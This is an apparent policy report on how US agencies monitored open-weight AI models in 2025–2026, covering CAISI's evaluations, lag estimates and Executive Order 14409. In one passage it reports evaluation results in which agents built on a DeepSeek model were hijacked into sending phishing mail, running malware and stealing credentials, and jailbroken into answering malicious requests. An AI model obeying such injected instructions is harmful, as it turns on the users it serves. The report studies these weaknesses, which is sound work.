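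**The Energy Department.** The White House kept the department involved in testing and asked it to help collect intelligence on foreign AI projects. The progress that the Wilson Center could document was in infrastructure. The department identified 16 federal sites that might host data centers, chose four for a first round, and offered about $1.9 billion for power grid upgrades. Its nuclear security agency opened a cloud service for classified data. The department's laboratories remain part of the TRAINS taskforce on national security testing, so they may well be studying model risks out of public view.

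The White House asked the intelligence agencies to gather and share information on advanced foreign AI projects, and asked the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to lead work on understanding and controlling AI systems. The intelligence work could contribute a good deal to a monitoring program because it might warn officials about a foreign open-weight model before its release, but outsiders can hardly check it. Two presidential memoranda offer some public evidence. One directed agencies to speed up their access to advanced models and plan for high-security computing, and the other dealt with cloud security. According to the Wilson Center's description, both are mainly about the government's own use of AI.

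In June 2026 the administration took two steps that the plan did not propose. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that President Trump signed an executive order letting the National Security Agency decide which models are "covered frontier models" for a voluntary review before release. The administration also used a temporary export control to limit foreigners' access to a new Anthropic model after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards. Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, warned that restricting access to America's best models could undercut the previous year's strategy, Axios (2026) reported.

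The export control is somewhat relevant to NTIA's eighth element because it suggests that officials can restrict a model quickly when they want to. But it worked only because the developer still controlled who could use the model, and officials improvised it rather than following a plan they had ready.

### The agreements of May 2026

CAISI moved further than any other agency in the direction NTIA had wanted. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted that the announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering closer oversight of new models.

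Some terms of CAISI's agreements would suit a program that uses closed models to forecast the capabilities of open ones. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. A closed model in that state is probably the best available guide to what a later open model could do for an attacker. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS taskforce.

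NIST said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. It did not say how many were of open-weight models, and it gave no list or breakdown that would show the number.

Few of the evaluations may have involved open-weight models. NIST reported "more than 40 such evaluations" immediately after describing the tests that its agreements make possible. Read literally, that total covers tests done with a developer's cooperation and excludes tests of any model that CAISI downloaded. The five companies do not release the weights of their leading models, though Google and Microsoft have released the weights of smaller ones, and CAISI may have tested some of those. Meta, whose early releases did much to start the debate over open weights, was not among the five.

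CAISI does test some open models. The Wilson Center named three assessments that CAISI had published by August 2026, all of Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and, jointly with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Kimi K3. The Wilson Center took these as evidence of "an operating evaluation function rather than a single report", which is close to the continuous work that NTIA asked for. It also found no public record of how agencies use the findings when they buy AI systems or protect critical infrastructure. NTIA's program needed agencies to use the findings as much as it needed the testing.

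### CAISI's money and leadership

The Action Plan names CAISI in at least 15 of its recommendations. Besides testing models from American companies and from US adversaries, the center was to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, write testing guidelines for other agencies, hold meetings on evaluation twice a year, help companies protect their models from theft, and contribute to plans for AI incidents.

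CAISI's budget for this work is about $10 million a year. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, puts this at about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives. In the explanatory statement for the 2026 spending law, Congress directed "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million to expand that work through CAISI, so the center could receive less than $10 million (quoted by Federal Budget IQ). Kratsios told Congress in January 2026 that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). Three months later, the president's 2027 budget request proposed cuts to NIST, the center's parent agency (Government Executive, *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump's FY27 budget*, 2026). The House Science Committee has since advanced a bill to write CAISI into law and authorize its funding.

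The center has also lacked steady leadership. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired that person within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would fill in. Raman was still doing both jobs in November, and other staff had also left by then.

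The White House was gaining more control of the center. Around April, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage it. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. By then the center had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Trump had ordered agencies in September to stop using the term "artificial intelligence", according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026).

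People who follow the center disagree about whether the move will help it. Some critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. NTIA's design depended on honest measurements and on someone with the power to act on them, so it would benefit from both independence and influence.

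The more immediate loss was public access to CAISI's new findings. In late June 2026, Senator Ted Budd wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross about reports that CAISI had been directed to stop publishing its findings on advanced models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). By November, the center had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press. That conflicts with NTIA's call for public test results, and people outside government now depend largely on what CAISI had already released.

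## CAISI's published tests of Chinese open-weight models

Between September 2025 and July 2026, CAISI tested several Chinese open-weight models and published the results. It did not need the developers' permission, because anyone can download the weights. It began with a broad comparison of DeepSeek's 2025 models and American models, then tested Kimi K2 Thinking. By May 2026, when it reported on DeepSeek V4 Pro, it was estimating how many months China trailed the US. CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2 in July 2026, and later that month UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

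### DeepSeek's 2025 models

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that became widely known in January 2025 for R1, an open-weight model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released on September 30, 2025, compares three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of the American models, only gpt-oss had open weights. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, or scored sets of tasks. Some were public, and others were private ones that CAISI had built with universities and federal agencies. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), this was the most comprehensive comparison of DeepSeek with leading American models that any government agency had published.

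The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model, which Axios identified as GPT-5-mini, performed about as well as V3.1 across 13 benchmarks and, by CAISI's measure, cost 35% less on average.

CAISI also tested whether AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email, would follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to do so as agents based on leading American models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details in simulations. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8%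 for the American models. NIST reported that the DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading or inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

Downloads of DeepSeek models from sharing sites had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that, by some measures, modified Chinese models on public sites outnumbered contributions from the major American providers combined. Download counts are only a rough measure of usage, since a single download might serve one hobbyist or a company with millions of customers.

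Not all of these results bear on NTIA's question of how much danger published weights add. The hijacking rate matters mostly to companies that build products on DeepSeek. The jailbreak rate matters less than it might seem, because people who have the weights can remove a model's refusals instead of jailbreaking it. CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) acknowledges this, describing results from prompting alone as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse an open-weight model. The capability scores are the most informative results for judging marginal risk.

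However, officials mostly drew conclusions about whose products to buy. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the results showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Representative Darin LaHood hoped the results would win votes for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, Axios reported. The ban could protect government data, but it would not stop an attacker who downloads the weights.

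### Kimi K2 Thinking

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking on November 6, 2025. CAISI tested it that month and published the results on December 12. It used eight benchmarks and compared the scores with those of the models it had tested earlier. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each of five models solved.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 (closed) | Opus 4 (closed) | gpt-oss (open) | Kimi K2 Thinking (open) | DeepSeek V3.1 (open) |
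|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 83.2 | 82.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 86.2 |
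| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 84.3 | 77.6 |

CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it was released, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. Its weakness was tasks that take an agent many steps. It nearly equaled GPT-5 on knowledge questions and did slightly better on one mathematics contest, but it solved 40% of the tasks on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with GPT-5's 73.5%. The American open-weight model gpt-oss also beat it on Cybench, so anyone worried about what hackers could download in late 2025 had reason to look at an American model as well as the Chinese ones.

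For political content, CAISI measured how often a model's answers aligned with Communist Party talking points. Kimi K2 Thinking aligned with about 26% of them in Chinese, much like R1-0528, but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A test in English alone would have missed most of the censorship. CAISI had added questions since September, so these scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

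Kimi K2 Thinking did not spread widely at first. A month after release, it had only 10% as many Hugging Face downloads as R1 had at the same age, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss. CAISI published no hijacking or jailbreak results for the model.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro on May 1, 2026, about a week after the model's release. CAISI compared it mainly with three closed American models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The evaluation covered capability and cost but gave no results on hijacking, jailbreaks, political content or adoption.

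The nine benchmarks covered five domains. Developers were unlikely to have seen two of them: PortBench, a private CAISI benchmark in which a model rewrites software tools in another programming language, and a restricted set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The cyber test, CTF-Archive-Diamond, consisted of 285 difficult hacking exercises. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with CAISI's overall score in the last row.

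| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench (software) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79 | 63 | No result | 46 |
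| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| Overall score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. The table gives some support to both comparisons. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics contests and on FrontierScience, but scored well below it on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The eight-month figure therefore depends on how CAISI combined the benchmarks.

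### From benchmark scores to one scale

CAISI combined the benchmark results using a method based on item response theory (IRT), a set of statistical tools that psychologists developed for exams. An examiner using IRT uses the same set of answers to estimate both how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treated the models as students and the benchmark tasks as questions. Averaging the percentages would have been misleading, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and CAISI had not given every model the same ones.

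The calculation starts with a grid that records which models solved which tasks. Each model *i* has an unknown capability, θ<sub>i</sub>, and each task *j* has an unknown difficulty, δ<sub>j</sub>. The probability that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

p<sub>ij</sub> = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>)</sup>)

If capability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of success. The chance approaches 100% as capability rises above difficulty and zero as it falls below. A computer then searches for the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the whole grid. CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally, so that a domain with many tests would not dominate.

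CAISI reports capability on a scale like chess Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success and a 200-point lead means about 3.2 times the odds. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 and a 91% chance is odds of about 10.

The models and numbers in this example are invented. Two closed models and one open model each attempt a set of easy tasks and a set of hard ones.

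| Invented model | Release date | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed A | January 2030 | 50% | 9% | 600 |
| Closed B | January 2031 | 91% | 50% | 1000 |
| Open X | January 2031 | 76% | 24% | 800 |

Closed A has odds of 1 on the easy tasks and 0.1 on the hard ones. Closed B has odds of 10 and 1, ten times A's on both sets, so it scores 400 points above A. The scale's starting point is arbitrary, and here A gets 600 points and B gets 1000. Open X has odds of about 3.2 and 0.32, about 3.2 times A's, so it scores 800.

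The score can be converted into a lag by drawing a straight line between A and B on a graph of score against release date. Closed models gained 400 points in twelve months, so the line reaches 800 in July 2030. Open X reached 800 in January 2031, a lag of six months.

Real results are less consistent, because a model can be strong in mathematics and weak in hacking, and the computer can only find the best compromise. The method works well even when some results are missing. CAISI fitted 16 benchmarks and 35 models together, although it had results for V4 Pro on only nine benchmarks and estimated that model's score on the hacking exercises from a sample of the exercises.

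### How CAISI arrived at eight months

V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1260. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task, so if V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

CAISI measured the gap in time by finding the older American model that V4 Pro matched. This was GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, about eight months before V4 Pro. CAISI also drew trend lines through the best American and Chinese models, and the American line tended to lead by roughly eight months. According to its GLM-5.2 evaluation, CAISI draws such lines using only the models that beat every earlier model from the same country. The lines start from the time of OpenAI's o1, when leading models began to reason at length before answering.

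The statistical margin of error in V4 Pro's score is small, at 28 points either way by CAISI's estimate. The best American models gained about 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so 28 points corresponds to about two weeks of progress. The choice of benchmarks matters far more. Among the nine benchmarks V4 Pro took, the three on which it trailed Opus 4.6 the most carry half of the total weight, because CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 are each the only test in their domain.

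CAISI's estimate also changed quickly. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI found its overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, an American model from six months earlier, December 2025. On a separate scale for cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

### Other measurements of the lag

In July 2026, UK AISI published its own estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones, the comparison NTIA had wanted, but only for hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025.

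The range comes from two kinds of test. One consisted of 70 narrow tasks, which ranged from exercises for technically minded novices to problems for experts with more than ten years of experience. Models had five attempts at each task, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which CAISI had also matched it with. The other kind required models to break into a simulated company network of about 20 computers through a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considered the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests. It also thought its methods slightly underestimated the open models, since it had made no special effort to get their best performance.

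AISI's finding that the gap had narrowed is suggestive at best, because it rests on two open models from 2026 and on earlier internal tests. AISI's December follow-up, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that the gap had "broadly held". Moonshot AI's new model matched a closed Anthropic model from June on three simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. In July, AISI did not know whether open models would repeat the large jump that closed models made in the spring, but this result suggests that they mostly have.

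*Open-weight models*, by the AI research group Epoch AI, lists an average lag between open and closed models in general capability of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a longer lag in hacking, with the leading open model, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used data on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Its report *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, with closed models able to handle tasks 1.74 times as long.

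*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest of the recent estimates, based on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

| Estimate by | Date | What it covers | Lag |
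|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | Five domains, China behind the US | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall and on cyber tasks | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
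| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General capability | 3 months |

### Why the estimates differ

V4 Pro offers the clearest comparison because several evaluators measured it within a short time. CAISI put it eight months behind and DeepSeek about two. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses the Artificial Analysis index, gives 2.2 months. Since the model was the same, most of the difference must come from the tests and how evaluators combined them.

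Open models tend to lag further behind on private tests than on public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found lags of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones. This may be because public questions end up in training data, or because developers tune their models to do well on famous tests. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, suspected some such tuning in Kimi K3. Private tests may also involve less familiar work. Clark suggested that open models sometimes generalize less well than closed ones, which would also explain why GLM-5.2 fell further behind on AISI's simulated networks than on AISI's narrow tasks.

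Subject matter has a less consistent effect on the lag. Epoch AI found a longer lag in hacking than in general capability, but CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which was especially good at software and cyber tasks. Which subject has the longer lag may therefore depend on which company has the leading open model at the time.

Evaluators also measure the lag on different dates. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026, and 93 days behind on December 3, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. Measured this way, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, so an estimate made on the day of a major release will be shorter than one made just before it. An average over several months, such as Epoch AI's, is a better guide to how much warning a government can usually expect.

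CAISI also compared models by country, while the others compared open models with closed ones. This made little difference in 2026, when the best open models were mostly Chinese.

The current estimates of the gap are all eight months or less, which is at the short end of NTIA's expectation that open models would catch up "within months or years". Officials may have somewhat more warning than these estimates suggest, because CAISI's agreements let it test some closed models before release and, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

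Risk can also grow while the lag between open and closed models stays steady. AISI found in December that the gap had held while the hacking ability of freely available models had increased. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders need to know about that ability whether open models acquired it three months or eight months after closed ones.

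### Objections to the tests and comparisons

Outsiders cannot check private benchmarks, which is their main drawback. PortBench, for example, accounts for much of the difference between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 in software engineering, yet CAISI has published only a short description of it. When Z.ai said that GLM-5.2's coding ability fell between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, CAISI replied that the model was significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6, citing its own benchmark, which Z.ai could not run.

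Keeping tests private has a purpose, however, since a published test soon stops measuring how a model handles unfamiliar problems. CAISI also said it had committed to its benchmarks in advance and had not chosen them based on V4 Pro's results. This is a good reply to the suspicion that it picked tests on which a Chinese model would do badly, but it does not settle whether these benchmarks, weighted this way, are the right measure of general capability. CAISI could help settle that by publishing the lag with and without each private test, which would not reveal any questions.

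A tester can also make a model look weak by running it badly. CAISI guarded against this by using DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproducing the company's own score on GPQA-Diamond. For GLM-5.2, it used a prompt from Z.ai on the mathematics tests and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. Small differences between models may therefore reflect how they were prompted rather than how capable they are.

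A single scale has its own drawbacks, because the version of IRT that CAISI chose assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply and that one number can describe a model's ability. CAISI said it chose this version because it was simple and predicted results well. In a separate 2026 report, AI 800-3, NIST argued that explicit statistical models make benchmark results more accurate and reliable and can show how hard individual tasks are. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, instead compared models only on benchmarks from the same era and set the best result in each era to 100. This avoids putting the tests of 2023 and 2026 on one scale, but it measures the gap in points rather than months.

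CAISI's cost comparisons depend heavily on the choice of American model. In 2025, CAISI found DeepSeek more expensive by comparing it with one inexpensive American model. By 2026, CAISI had a stated rule excluding American models that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, the unit of text that developers bill for. That left only GPT-5.4 mini, and V4 Pro was cheaper than it on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

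CAISI's rule is clear, but it excludes the expensive models against which V4 Pro has its greatest cost advantage. AISI compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, which had performed similarly on AISI's narrow hacking tasks. On tasks that both models solved every time, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. CAISI's comparison is useful to a business choosing the cheapest adequate model, but AISI's is probably more informative for estimating how many more attackers could afford a given level of help.

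The security comparisons raise a similar question about fairness. In the GLM-5.2 evaluation, CAISI tested how well the American models resisted misuse with their companies' extra safeguards on, including filters for dangerous topics. It tested GLM-5.2 without added filters, since that is how people would run it on their own machines. This is reasonable for judging what a downloaded model will do, but less fair to a company that offers GLM-5.2 as a service and adds its own filters.

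### The tests as monitoring

The evaluations contribute most to NTIA's fifth element, measuring the lag. CAISI developed a repeatable method, explained the mathematics and applied it to new models as they appeared. This is nearly what NTIA had suggested, which was to compare performance on complex tasks over time, except that CAISI compares countries. The evaluations also serve the first element, audits and transparency, because CAISI tested open models directly and published its results. CAISI contributed a little to the third element, research, by building new benchmarks with outside researchers.

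CAISI also became faster. Its report on R1 appeared eight months after the model's release, but later reports took five weeks for Kimi K2 Thinking, about a week for V4 Pro and three weeks for GLM-5.2. All of them came too late for NTIA's second element, which called for testing before publication. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai had no obligation to give an American agency early access, so CAISI probably could not test their models before release without their cooperation.

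CAISI measured capability in every report, but its other measurements varied. It tested hijacking in September 2025 and July 2026 but reported no hijacking results for the two models in between. It published adoption figures for the 2025 DeepSeek models and Kimi K2 Thinking, but not for V4 Pro. Officials would therefore have only scattered data on whether Chinese models were becoming more secure or more popular.

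**American open-weight models.** None of these evaluations had an American open-weight model as its main subject. CAISI tested gpt-oss in 2025 only for comparison with Chinese models, and the three American models in V4 Pro's results table were all closed. Under NTIA's approach, the developer's nationality would not have mattered, since an attacker can download an American model just as easily as a Chinese one. The omission was less serious for most of 2026, when the strongest open models were Chinese. By Raschka's figures, Amazon's Ergo was about three months behind the best of them, so testing the Chinese leader gives a rough upper limit on what American open models can do. The limit does not hold in every subject, as gpt-oss's Cybench result shows.

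CAISI has published little about biological risk in these models. None of its main findings on DeepSeek's 2025 models concerned biological weapons, and neither did its published results for Kimi K2 Thinking or V4 Pro. GPQA and FrontierScience include some biology, but these are academic questions. The GLM-5.2 evaluation was the first of these evaluations to include a set of sensitive biological requests. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models.

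In that test, however, CAISI graded whether a model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct, so detailed but useless instructions would count as a bad result. NTIA's worked example called for experts to judge how much a model would help someone make a weapon, which they cannot determine from a refusal rate. The nonprofit SaferAI came closer to that kind of assessment. It found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biological tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, and the model refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was given. CAISI may hold more detailed biological results that it considers too sensitive to publish.

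CAISI did not attach a threshold to any of its results. Its cyber scale could serve as one of NTIA's indicators with little change, because it gives a single number that testers can update with each new model. An agency would still have to choose a score and decide what to do when an open model reached it. For example, it might tell hospitals and power companies to install security fixes within days once a downloadable model could match a particular closed one at writing cyberattacks. When GLM-5.2 reached the level of Opus 4.6, CAISI reported the match and the date of the older model, but its evaluation did not name an agency that should respond or a later score that should trigger a response.

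## The June 2026 executive order and its exemption for open-weight models

On June 2, 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which directed the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which AI models have cyber capabilities advanced enough for a voluntary government review before release. The order thus called for a capability threshold for government action, which CAISI's evaluations had lacked. But the threshold is secret, and the framework officials completed in August for these reviews reportedly excludes open-weight models.

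### From Mythos to the order

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that a new closed model, Claude Mythos Preview, could exploit flaws in major operating systems and applications on its own. The company kept the model from the public and gave it to about 50 organizations so they could find and fix flaws in their software. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add another 70, citing national security and doubts that the company had enough computing power.

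Mythos was the first model to cause panic in the government, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched its capabilities, so officials could no longer rely on one company's caution to contain those capabilities. Axios reported that the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, 15 months after Trump had set out to free AI from government constraints.

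A draft that Politico published on May 22 would have given the government 90 days with each model. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, quotes a consultant as saying that Trump put off signing it after objections from the industry, including from David Sacks, his former AI adviser. Trump said he was concerned that such a policy could weaken America's technological lead, O'Brien of the Associated Press reported. The version he signed less than two weeks later allows up to 30 days.

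Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, called the postponed draft nearly identical to the final order. That seems fair of the structure, but the final order's shorter window gives testers a third of the time the draft allowed. Officials could also get up to two months less notice of what open models will later be able to do.

### How a model becomes a covered frontier model

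The Federal Register published the order on June 5 as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The process has four steps:

1. The government develops the benchmarks and sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others from the Pentagon.
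2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on meets the threshold.
3. If the model does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early to help protect critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, though press accounts usually describe them as coming before public release. The government may therefore see a model well over a month before the public does if the partners have it for a while first.

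The order also reduced the role of CAISI, which had led such testing under the Action Plan. The three agencies must consult the Commerce Department, acting through the director of NIST, among other offices on the process as a whole, but the NSA's director is not required to consult Commerce about the designation.

Trump included a clause under which nothing in the section on frontier models lets officials require developers to get a license or other government approval before they build, publish or distribute a new model. This clearly covers publishing weights, so officials could not use the order to make an open-weight developer submit a model for testing.

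However, the clause limits only what officials may do under that section. The order elsewhere preserves agencies' powers under other laws, so the government can still restrict models. The administration used one of those powers the same month, when it imposed the temporary export control on Anthropic.

Observers disagree about how voluntary the reviews are in practice. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that industry executives considered it risky to bypass them, particularly if someone later raised safety concerns about a model. OpenAI delayed its latest class of tools while the administration finished the framework. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called the arrangement "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime", and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street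 Institute called it a "de facto licensing regime". A company that needs the government's goodwill probably feels obliged to take part, but only developers whose models the framework covers face this pressure.

### The framework of August 2026

The 60 days ended on August 1. Two days later, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported that the framework was final, and on August 4 the White House reviewed it with staff from leading AI companies. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House had no plans to publish it. Almost everything outsiders know about it comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Most of these people are anonymous, but their accounts agree on the main points.

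According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered frontier model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. Officials from various agencies would take part in the reviews. During the 30 days, the developer would store the model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit its own employees' access.

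That last rule could have wide effects. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pointed out that many earlier proposals for governing AI overlooked companies' internal use of unreleased models. Officials also asked companies to submit models as close as possible to their final form. Testing near-final models should make the results a better guide to the released product, but the government learns about new capabilities later than it would from early versions.

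The framework may apply to very few companies. Ramkumar's sources say Anthropic, OpenAI and Google will probably have to work with the administration, while Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, might not. CAISI's older testing agreements include xAI and Microsoft, so they may cover companies that the new framework does not.

Three people familiar with the policy confirmed to Politico that the framework excludes open models entirely (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Axios added that the framework has an explicit clause against interpreting it as restricting open models that are already out.

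Officials seem to have added the exemption as they wrote the framework. The order Trump signed refers to "AI models" and never mentions open weights, so the NSA could in principle have applied its threshold to any model, however the developer planned to release it. Officials could presumably remove the exemption without a new order.

On August 4, officials told industry representatives that they were considering adding open-weight models to the framework, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*, an article in the Daily Signal. Some people in the industry also said the framework would change as the technology developed. The government might therefore review an open model later if its capabilities jumped, but Mitchell's sources gave no score or event that would trigger a review. Without one, officials would have to start debating the rule when they needed to apply it.

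It is also unclear whether open-weight developers can submit models voluntarily. Nolan found that even companies working with open weights did not know whether they could, or what would happen if they did. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". A developer that wanted an official test before publishing its weights, which is roughly what NTIA had in mind, may therefore have no way to get one through the framework.

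### American and Chinese open models

Press accounts differ on which open models are exempt. Politico's sources said the policy would not apply to open-weight models at all, while the Wall Street Journal described an exemption for open models "made by U.S. companies". The Journal's wording could mean that Chinese open models remain subject to review.

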